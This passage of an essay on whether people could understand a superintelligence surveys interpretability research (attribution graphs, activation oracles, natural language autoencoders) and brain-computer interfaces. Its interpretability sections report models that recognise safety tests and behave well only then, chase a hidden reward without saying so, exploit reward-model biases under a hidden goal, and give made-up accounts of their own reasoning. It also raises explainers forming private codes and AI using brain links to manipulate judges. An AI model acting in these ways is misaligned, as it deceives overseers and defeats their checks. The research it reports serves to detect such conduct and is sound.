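Researchers draw attribution graphs to show how a network gets from one active feature to another, which a list of those features doesn't show. Each graph covers one prompt and one answer. To make one, researchers record which features are active at each layer, estimate how much each one strengthens or weakens later features and the final answer, and draw an arrow for each influence. They then remove the weak influences and group features that seem to do the same job.

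Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what such graphs showed in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, the model first activated features for Texas, which combined with the request for a capital to produce "Austin". The graph is a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features with California ones. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital and had not just memorised the answer.

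The researchers also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One route through the network estimated the size of the sum, while a parallel route computed its last digit. Suppose the estimate placed the sum between 88 and 97. Since 6 plus 9 ends in 5, the sum must also end in 5, and 95 is the only number in that range that does.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. That method is correct, but the network hadn't used it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them internally without that guidance. If so, Claude wasn't lying, because it had no knowledge of its own method and gave the usual one instead.

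The difference matters to anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and you would expect Claude to make that mistake for the same reason if you relied on its description. The graph would lead you to expect a wrong answer ending in 5 whenever the estimate was too far off, including 105, which a forgotten carry would never produce. Someone who understands the graph can also apply the method to a new sum, such as 47 plus 28, and see how the network would probably reach 75. This counts as comprehension by the test of applying reasons to a new case, and the model's own account would not have provided it.

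Written steps can be just as misleading. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought matched its features, including one for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, and they found no evidence of that calculation in the network. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

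These were short, simple prompts. Anthropic says its method captured only a fraction of the network's computation, and that people needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. A traffic plan might involve hundreds of pages of reasoning.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers have since trained AI models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained copies of a model to answer questions about the original's activations, such as whether it was following a hidden instruction. The training questions had known answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists three kinds: questions about instructions hidden from the user, yes-or-no questions about the text, and requests to predict the words just before or after a given point. The oracles did at least as well as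 the best existing methods on tests of detecting hidden behaviour, including tests with kinds of question absent from their training.

An oracle might answer correctly without reading the model's thoughts. Activations contain traces of the text the model has just read, so the oracle might reconstruct that text and answer as any reader of it could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, and that current oracles also give vague answers and make things up. Their changes to training made oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

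Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. They train two models together. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If it succeeds, the paragraphs must have contained most of the information. The score is

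1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of texts. They then score about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

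The paragraphs can score well without being true or even readable. For example, the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code in which "rabbit" stood for tax law. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

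They also tested whether editing an explanation would change the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but hidden instructions said it would earn a reward for an even one. It almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those explanations, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then chose odd numbers much more often. This supports the explanations more strongly than their plausibility alone would, because the edit changed both what the model seemed to believe about the reward and which numbers it chose. In another experiment, replacing a planned rhyme about a rabbit with one about a mouse worked only about half the time.

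The method has also helped engineers find an unsuspected fault in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any, as though the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. This led the team to search for training examples that might be responsible, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

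Individual statements in the explanations are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were more reliable, as were those that recurred from one token to the next. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that, in the same research, the rate of false statements doesn't fall with more training. These checks cover only statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. There is no similar way to check a statement about what the model believed.

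Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to deal with this when they studied whether models know that people are testing them. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the explanation of any sampled token referred to a test. On 10 of 16 sets of test questions, they counted more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. On real programming work they counted 2 of 50 cases, both of them conversations about designing tests. Rewriting questions to sound more realistic lowered the share of responses counted or left it unchanged. So the method seems to detect something that the chain of thought leaves out, but it can also miss things. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model wrote about being tested more often than the sampled explanations referred to it.

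### How much people can hope to read

Amodei argued in April 2025 that researchers could eventually give an AI model something like an MRI scan, which would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on this happening within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei based his optimism on the rapid progress from single units to features and then to graphs, and on an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a fault that others had deliberately trained into a model. But he feared that AI might advance too quickly for the scan to be ready in time, and he called for more researchers and for government measures to gain time.

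Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed by the results. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Models had also begun to reason at length and use software tools, so researchers had far more to explain than how one prompt passes through the layers. The team had expected detectors built from features to handle unfamiliar data better than simpler detectors, but they mostly didn't. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, DeepMind's Neel Nanda, a founder of the field, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably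 dead".

The team prefers to start from a practical problem and try the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, largely because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one not, and subtracted the difference from its activations during the safety tests. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't need to know how the network recognised a test, and methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better.

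Some researchers think this approach gives up too much. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, so researchers who demand a practical benefit within ten years may miss the most important discoveries. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that people who judge every tool by its results on practical tasks will end up with tools that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the network. It also argues that natural language autoencoders are a bad compromise, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and the verbaliser may have invented the statement.

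The two companies' positions are closer than they seem. Amodei's scan would need to detect dangerous tendencies reliably, but it wouldn't need to explain the whole network, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces thoughts. The results so far favour the DeepMind team's view of how to reach that goal. Anthropic's most useful recent tool describes activations incompletely and with many errors, and sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help AI investigators in the audit described below. Unlike a tumour, however, a capable model may know about the tools and change what they show. Partial tools can still find problems in such a model, but a clean scan is much weaker evidence that there are none.

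### Access, comprehension and the words in between

Developers have full access to their models. They can record every activation, run the same prompt a thousand times and change a single number in the model to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a person. People outside the companies usually have much less access. Davies and Bearman want developers to show qualified outsiders raw chains of thought and details of the network's design. They accept that companies have some good reasons to be reluctant, such as the risk that rivals could train their own models on the material.

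Most people could do as little with this much access as a dog could with a perfect brain scan, so interpretability helps by making some of it comprehensible. In the addition example, it succeeded completely for one small calculation. The explanations that mention tests or rewards are less complete, because they identify something the model takes into account without showing how it weighs this against everything else. They could still be valuable. Dogs are worst at recognising purposes that extend beyond the present moment, and a hidden purpose is also what the council would most want to know about. If the planning system's activations repeatedly included the idea of getting the plan past the council, the members would have a reason to distrust the system even if they couldn't follow the plan.

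All these methods require people to describe what they find in words, so they work best when the model's concepts are close to human ones. Suppose the planning system used a feature that became active for certain combinations of junctions, school holidays and drivers' habits, and people who read the strongest examples couldn't see what they had in common. They could measure the feature, amplify it and record how the plan changed. After enough trials they might predict its effects quite well, but they would not know why the system used it. Similarly, Schut and colleagues could locate AlphaZero's chess concepts in the network but not fully describe them.

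A verbaliser would have to write something for the same feature, and might produce "unusual congestion patterns", which would be roughly true but would leave out what made the concept useful. A reconstruction score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that the words don't account for 20 to 40% of the variation in activations. The score doesn't show whether the missing part is unimportant detail or ideas for which people have no words. A superintelligence with many concepts of its own could therefore look more human than it was, because the translation into words would keep the familiar parts and lose the rest.

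### Who checks the explainer

People can't read millions of features or the explanations of millions of activations, so AI systems increasingly do the reading too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate a smaller Claude model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The smaller model secretly exploited the supposed biases of the AI systems that score answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. When Sonnet could use a natural language autoencoder, it sometimes discovered why the model did this, even without seeing the data that had taught the model to do it. With only a sparse autoencoder, Sonnet found features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the reason for them. Claude Opus 4.6 graded Sonnet's reports using rules that two of the researchers had checked against their own judgements of 22 reports.

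A person who reads the final grade relies on a verbaliser, an investigator and a grader, all built from versions of Claude. Each may make mistakes, and because they are related, they may make the same ones. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles in which further training has created blind spots for particular concepts. An investigator who relied on such an oracle's answers would wrongly conclude that the concept was absent.

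How people question an oracle also affects its answers. In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, small changes in wording shifted oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up answer about memorable brand names. The researchers prefer unprompted explanations partly because a question about Russian, for example, can itself suggest that the answer involves Russian.

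It is harder to know whether an explainer would tell the truth about a dishonest model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser might, even though it begins as a copy of that model, because its training rewards it for including as much of the activation as it can. This is reasonable, but the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can use the words, not on whether a person would understand them. In some early experiments that skipped practice on summaries, the explanations became garbled as the reconstruction score rose. The researchers think that enough training would probably push the two models towards a private code, though they haven't seen this in their later work.

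Mathematicians can accept a proof from a system they don't trust because a proof checker can verify it. Nobody has a similar program for checking that an activation means "this user is Russian". The closest substitute is to use the explanation to predict something that people can observe without the explainer's help, such as whether changing the reward to a penalty will produce more odd numbers. An explanation that passes many such tests deserves some trust regardless of who wrote it, much as the colour-blind man could trust his friend's claim about the two balls after enough correct answers. Two rival explainers could also challenge each other's accounts, as in a debate. But the man's test worked because his friend could not see the coin. A model that can detect when people are testing an explanation of it may behave as the explanation predicts only during the tests.

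## Brain-computer interfaces and the bandwidth argument

Proof checkers, debates and interpretability tools are meant to help people without changing them, but Elon Musk proposes to change people themselves. In 2016 he founded Neuralink to make brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. When he said that humans might end up like house cats beside an advanced AI, he suggested adding a digital layer to the brain to avoid this.

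Musk's argument depends on bandwidth, the number of bits of information a channel carries per second. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. Musk claims that people put out information very slowly, that this slowness is what will separate them from AI, and that a fast enough link between brain and computer would remove it. If he is right about all three, people with the link could keep up with AI.

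In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk estimated that a person's average output is less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. He said that for an AI that could communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree".

He counts a token as one bit, which is too low, because an English word carries about five bits by the method described below. Even at five bits a word, someone would have to produce more than 17,000 words a day to average one bit per second, and most people probably produce fewer. His figure is therefore about right as an average, but it includes the hours when people are asleep or have nothing to say. People can communicate much faster when they try.

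### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the speed of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry nearly five bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about one, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 had people guess the next letter of a text. The typist's rate is then

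2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Meister explained the result to The Transmitter by saying that the typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second, and it takes ten bits to pick one out of a thousand. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

The typist's fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and spent the other seven seconds turning it. If hands were much slower than minds, inspection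 should have taken a far smaller share of the time. In another contest, a champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which takes 226 bits, at 18 bits per second.

The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. The same survey lists rates of about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. One study of 17 languages estimated the rate of speech at 39 bits per second, but the method used for the typist gives only 13. The choice of method matters little to Musk's argument, because he hopes for a gain of a thousand times or more.

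Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the study's findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). He may well be right, since the brain constantly makes small corrections during walking. But people don't use those processes to follow an argument, so a higher rate for walking would not support Musk's case.

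Musk's argument would be stronger if people thought much faster than they act. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the estimates come from people using their natural bodies, and that nobody has measured whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings. Zheng and Meister doubt that it does, and call the belief in such a stream the "Musk illusion". They argue that a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which feels like having them all at once, but that the thoughts come one after another. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes were implanted in it, and that he could use a telephone instead.

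### What implants can read

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. He had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans and controls movement.

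Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close to a neuron can pick them up. When Arbaugh tries to move his hand, the pulses form patterns that depend on the direction he intends. A program called a decoder learns from examples which patterns go with which movements, and can then turn new patterns into cursor movements.

Researchers also measure cursor control in bits. Someone who selects one of 1,024 squares every two seconds sends 5 bits per second. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Arbaugh's rate was twice the previous record and that he reached it with only 10 to 15% of the electrodes working.

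Devices that don't require surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband that picks up electrical signals from the forehead. When pointing, people reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the headband and about 5 to 6 with a mouse. The task differed from Neuralink's, so comparing each device with the mouse in its own test is safer than comparing the two devices directly.

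Speech decoders work on the same principle. The user tries to speak, electrodes record activity from brain areas that control speech, and software estimates the sounds and then the most likely words. Zheng and Meister cite a 2023 decoder that reached 62 words a minute, or 5 bits per second, about half the speed of their typist. It reportedly got roughly one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary, so the useful rate was lower. A 2021 decoder that turned imagined handwriting into text reached 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second.

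By late November 2026, Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people. It announced then that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. The regulator has not approved the implant itself, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The trial is open to people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. For someone who can't move or speak, even 5 bits per second is an enormous gain, but none of these devices lets a person communicate faster than a healthy person can talk.

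Musk expects that to change as the number of electrodes grows. He spoke of 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) within five years. Jiang argues that the benefit will not grow in proportion, because an interface's capacity to record signals differs from the information a decoder can extract from them, and both differ from what the user can choose and confirm. Better recordings should reduce errors and let a paralysed person communicate as fast as they can decide what to say. Beyond that point, a faster device would be idle most of the time between the user's decisions.

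### Writing into a brain

Devices can write much less into a brain than they can read out of it. The most direct attempts at writing stimulate the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to restore sight. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work with implanted electrodes, every patient was still legally blind. But in a European trial published in October 2025, a newer implant with 378 light-sensitive pixels let most of the people tested read letters again, though slowly and with the help of a camera mounted on glasses.

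Other devices stimulate the brain itself. Jiang cites an experiment in which a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm better when electrodes gave him a sense of touch. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington passed messages between people's brains without surgery, but each message was a single bit. A magnetic pulse either made the receiver see a flash of light, which meant "turn the block", or didn't, which meant "leave it".

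All these devices produce sensations such as flashes and pressure. Nobody has used one to give a person a new concept, or to convey a sentence except by making the person see or hear it. Jiang thinks a device is unlikely to give people instant skills, because a skill such as riding a bicycle depends on a particular body as well as a brain. A pattern of activity copied from a pianist would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas into the brain, as following a superintelligence would require.

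### Reaching more of the brain

Electrodes also cover very little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that even a thousand of them capture at most 0.001% of it. That may be enough to move a cursor, but thoughts involve activity in many places at once. Surgeons could implant more electrodes and place them deeper, but this would do more damage, and scarring can weaken the signals over time.

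Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes the company's plan to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain, while current implants reach a few millimetres. The company wants to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. It hasn't said how it would get the proteins there. Gene therapy is the obvious candidate, but no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. In September the company announced a partnership with a maker of ultrasound chips (Merge Labs and Butterfly Network, 2026).

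Aleph, another company, already uses ultrasound to map blood vessels in a living brain through the intact skull. Active neurons draw more blood, so changes in blood flow show where the brain is working. The method could cover far more of the brain than electrodes do, but blood flow takes seconds to respond, so the method is poorly suited to sending words quickly. A third company, Subsense, plans to use nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Subsense has recruited Kurzweil, an inventor who has long predicted that people will merge with machines.

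Blania, another founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that if very capable AI is coming, people need a way to use it to "understand things better". He considers a device that helps with this as important as AGI itself. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) makes the more modest claim that an interface which reads people's intentions would be a natural way to work with AI. It might well be, but it is much less clear whether it would help anyone understand more.

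### A proof delivered in 51 minutes

The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how a faster link could help someone trying to understand a machine's work. The proof has about 76,000 lines. If each line has 40 characters and each character carries one bit, as in English, the proof contains about 3 million bits. Receiving it at 10 bits per second would take a person three and a half days without sleep. At 1,000 bits per second it would take 51 minutes, and at Musk's megabit per second, three seconds.

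But a person can receive a proof without understanding it. A week after the shortened version came out, mathematicians still had no complete account, written for people, of its hardest part. Reading every line would have taken at most half of that week. They spent the time working out what the steps were for and why they worked. Someone who had received the proof in 51 minutes could perhaps have recited any line, which would have saved some looking up, but would still have had to do nearly all of that work.

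The eye already takes in far more information than a person can use. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the optic nerve up to about 100 million. A person selects perhaps ten bits per second to act on. The bottleneck is therefore somewhere after the eye, and a device that sent more data to the brain would not remove it. Likewise, a dog can hear its owner perfectly well, but a faster explanation of a mortgage would not help it understand one.

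Speed matters when people could follow an explanation but lack the time. If a council has until this afternoon to question a superintelligence about its traffic plan, members who could ask questions and absorb answers ten times faster would find more of the plan's flaws. But most of the delay in a difficult conversation comes from thinking about the last answer and deciding what to ask next, and a faster brain-computer interface wouldn't shorten that.

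Musk's own figures also give reason to doubt that people with a link could keep up. An AI communicating at a terabit per second would still be a million times faster than a person with a megabit link. If a gap in speed makes people seem like trees to an AI, people with a link would still seem like trees. And if the AI can do other work while it waits, or doesn't mind waiting, slow human speech is not the main obstacle.

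Musk does see one advantage in slow speech. He told Fridman that having only a few words forces people to work out what matters most in an idea. With a faster link, he said, they would probably become "far more verbose", which implies that some of the extra bandwidth would carry padding. He compared this to the way software has become bloated as computers have gained memory.

### A faster channel and a larger mind

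Ted Chiang's story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, published in *Nature* in June 2000, distinguishes the speed of a link from the ability to use what comes through it. Chiang wrote it as an editorial in a future scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. By then, enhanced people called metahumans make all the discoveries. They share their findings directly from brain to brain by "digital neural transfer", while ordinary humans get only translations into human language, which even the most brilliant of them find puzzling.

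The remaining human scientists have become interpreters. Some decipher old metahuman papers, and experiments confirm that they have understood at least one correctly. Others take apart metahuman devices to learn how they work. They are better off than a dog because they know what they are missing and make some progress in understanding it, but they are always working on ideas that the metahumans had years earlier.

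In the story, connecting an ordinary person to the network can't fix this, because neural transfer works only in a brain altered by gene therapy before its neurons begin to form. The parents of an altered child must either keep it off the network, which is a terrible deprivation, or watch it become incomprehensible to them, so almost no parents choose the therapy any more.

Chiang invented these details, so they are not evidence about real brains. But the story does show that Musk's argument treats two different improvements as one. A faster channel would let a person exchange more information per second, while a larger mind could hold more at once or form ideas that it couldn't form before. The metahumans have both, and their fast channel is useless to anyone without the larger mind. Giving a child the larger mind would not help the parents, who would have as much trouble understanding the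 child as they had understanding the metahumans.

### Adding memory and concepts

Some people therefore propose using implants to enlarge the mind itself. Deutsch expects technology to add memory and speed to the brain, and thinks people need nothing else. Extra memory could help substantially in the hardest cases, where a step of reasoning depends on hundreds of facts at once. Someone who could hold all those facts in mind, instead of about seven, might see directly why the step works.

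The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave several reasons for doubt in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brain surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, which a paralysed patient may accept but a healthy person has little reason to. He also argued that healthy people can get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body, using their eyes and hands. Zheng and Meister make a similar argument about patients, noting that a blind person could have a computer describe the scene aloud and that most paralysed people can give orders to a machine by voice.

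Bostrom's third objection is that more data would do little to improve thinking unless the parts of the brain that make sense of the data also improved. Those parts make up most of the brain, so the device would have to replace most of it. The device would then amount to an artificial general intelligence, which would not need to be implanted in a person.

He also doubted that anyone could copy ideas from one brain to another like files. Computers store documents in shared formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, depending on its experience. The neurons that stand for "debt" in one person have no fixed counterparts in someone else. To pass on the idea, a device would have to translate it into something both brains can use, and language already does that.

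Each objection has a reply. The risk would fall a great deal if ultrasound or some other method replaced surgery. Norman, a scientist who co-founded Merge Labs, told Core Memory that the technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new functions. As for translation, a brain might learn to use a new device by itself, just as a baby's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes. Bostrom considered this reply and asked why, if a brain can learn to find meaning in a new pattern of signals, we could not just show it the pattern on a screen.

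In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues trained monkeys to move a cursor with signals from their motor cortex, then changed which patterns of activity moved it in which direction. The monkeys adjusted within hours if the new rule used combinations of activity that their neurons already produced. They had much more trouble when it required new combinations, although later work found that they could learn some of these over several days of gradual training. Moving a cursor is very different from learning an unfamiliar theory, but the results fit the idea that a brain can adapt to a device if it has time.

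The best reply to Bostrom is that an implant would do something no screen can if it let a person think about more items at once. A laptop can store a million facts, but its owner still has to look them up and can think about only a few at a time. Bostrom's objections are therefore strong against an implant that works as a faster internet connection or a hard drive, but weaker against one that expands working memory.

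Nobody knows how to build the second kind. The closest result so far is from 2018, when Robert Hampson and colleagues improved epilepsy patients' scores in memory tests by about a third. They stimulated the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, with patterns based on its activity when the patients had remembered things successfully. This improved the patients' existing memory, but it didn't let them keep more in mind at once or give them new concepts.

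### Who is doing the thinking

A person connected closely enough to an AI might produce work with it that they could not have produced alone, but that wouldn't show that they understood the work. *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) gives an imagined example from 2027 involving Conduit, a company trying to turn brain signals recorded outside the head into text. Bashkansky puts on a headband and looks over an AI agent's work, feeling confused by a chart's labels, annoyed by a paragraph and curious about some symbols. Conduit's model uses information about language and the kinds of things Bashkansky might say to turn these "vague thoughts" into three clear written requests, and sends them off. Later, Bashkansky makes coffee and briefly thinks about a lunch planned for the next day, and the agent decides that a certain chart should be updated first.

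Bashkansky presents this as a happy future in which AI feels like an extension of oneself, and it does sound convenient. But the person in the scene supplies a feeling of confusion and a passing thought, while the models supply the wording, the tasks and some of the decisions. Even with their help, the three requests come to only 48 words in 30 seconds, or about 8 bits per second by the method used for the typist.

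Jiang distinguishes between what a device can detect in a brain and what the person means to say. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, have just read it or are trying not to say it. The person has to select and confirm a thought before it counts as theirs. Confirming takes time, so a system that always asked for confirmation would run at human speed. Skipping this step could make the system much faster, but more and more of what it sent would be its own guesses.

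Musk has suggested that humans could serve a more capable AI as a "source of will". He compares this with the brain, where the cortex does most of the planning but works largely to satisfy the older limbic system, which he associates with appetites and emotions. In a benign future, AI might similarly work to keep the human limbic system happy. This may be a good way to live, but the limbic system doesn't follow the cortex's reasoning, just as a dog can show that it wants a walk without understanding what its owner is thinking. That makes it an odd model for people who want to keep up with AI.

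A merged person could still understand things in the ordinary sense. If an implant helped a councillor grasp the traffic plan well enough to say what would go wrong if a bridge closed, it would matter little that some of the work took place in silicon, just as it matters little that mathematicians do some of theirs on paper. But the link might instead give her only a strong conviction that the plan was right. She would then still be relying on the AI's judgment, but it would feel like her own insight. She might even make up reasons for the conviction, as the patients with separated brain hemispheres did for their actions.

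One way to tell the difference would be to switch off the councillor's link for an hour and give her a new problem, much as the chess grandmasters were given new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves. If she could do nothing without it, she might only have borrowed its conclusions. The test wouldn't be decisive, because the implant might hold part of what she had learned, and anyone would do badly after losing part of their memory.

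### A link that runs both ways

A device that can put information into a brain can also influence it. Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, sometimes changes a patient's mood or makes them more impulsive as a side effect. A superintelligence with a precise link to a brain could cause such changes on purpose, and the person using the link might be unable to tell a belief they had reasoned their way to from one the device had made attractive. People can at least notice when somebody is trying to persuade them with words, and stop listening.

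Altman seems to have had doubts about a two-way link. According to R&D World, he told a press dinner that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, then added, "Maybe I want read-only." A read-only link would remove the most direct danger, but it would still give the AI a lot of information about the user. Jiang lists emotion, attention, fatigue and half-formed choices among the things a good enough interface could detect before the person reports them.

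An interface that let an AI read people's brains would weaken the methods they use to question a stronger mind. If the colour-blind man's friend could read his brain, she would know whether he had swapped the balls even if she couldn't tell them apart, so his test would tell him nothing. Models trained on people's approval have learned to mislead them from their verdicts alone. An AI that could also watch a judge's doubts rise and fall as it spoke would learn much faster which arguments removed them.

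Some of this danger depends on who controls the link. A simple decoder that turned a councillor's intended words into text, and sent the AI only the text, would reveal no more than a keyboard does. But it would be no faster than she can choose words. Sending the AI more of her brain activity directly could make the link faster, but it would also expose her more.

### Whether it could arrive in time

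Even a safe and useful interface might arrive too late to help. In 2016, the year Musk founded Neuralink, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. Ten years later, an AI system had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the best implants let people move a cursor about as fast as they could with a mouse. In the 2024 interview, Musk hoped that ten people would have the implant by the end of that year, but in January 2025 he counted three.

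The company has since sped up, but its new trial will test whether the device is safe and effective for people with a severe disease, and Silverman notes that the announcement didn't include the trial's length. Musk told Fridman that implants for healthy people should wait until thousands of patients have used them for years with minimal risk, though he wants to give patients faster-than-normal communication before then. Merge Labs, like its rivals, plans to start with patients, and Blania expects its work to take "probably" many years.

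AI could shorten the wait. OpenAI plans to help Merge Labs with scientific models, and a superintelligence might solve problems in neuroscience that would take people decades. People would still need to watch an implant's effects over several years, unless they trusted the superintelligence's prediction that the implant was safe. They would also have to trust the design, because few of them could check a device that rewired their memory and was built on neuroscience they had not yet learned. They would therefore have to rely on a superintelligence they couldn't understand to get the implant that was supposed to let them understand it.

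## Relying on a mind whose reasons cannot be followed

If people had to trust a superintelligence even to design their implants, their lives would depend heavily on how it treated them. Most people who have compared humans to pets had this dependence in mind. Some find the comparison comforting, because a pet dog gets food, warmth, company and medical care without understanding how its owner arranges any of it, and doesn't seem to mind.

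### What dogs get out of people

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* that dogs in effect manipulate humans. Dogs evolved beside people into animals that people are fond of, and people now buy them toys, clothes and advanced surgery. Cowen suggests that dogs are at least ten times smarter than people at winning human love. So a weaker party can benefit from a stronger one it doesn't understand, provided it has something the stronger one wants.

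In Cowen's model, though, the AI is the dog and people do the choosing. He expects them to keep and recommend the chatbots that please them most, so that chatbots become lovable by turning into what people want, much as dogs did, and both sides gain. If humans are the dogs, the superintelligence does the choosing. Cowen mentions that when people chose among real dogs, they tended to put down the nastier ones or keep them away from children, and they have spayed many of the others.

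Pet dogs are also luckier than most other dogs. By most estimates, the majority of the world's dogs roam freely, and in many places people shoot or poison strays. Even a pet may be killed if it bites a child. Dogs still fare far better than most species that have had dealings with humans, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to treat people like dogs is comparing people to one of the best-treated animals. Even so, owners decide what a cherished pet eats, where it lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies.

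The hopeful reading therefore assumes that the superintelligence would be fond of people, would stay fond of them, and would want for them roughly what they want for themselves. Humans may take so readily to puppies because they descend from animals that cared for their young and lived in groups, an ancestry a superintelligence would not share. Fondness can also give way to other concerns, as when an owner gives up a much-loved dog to move into a flat that bans pets.

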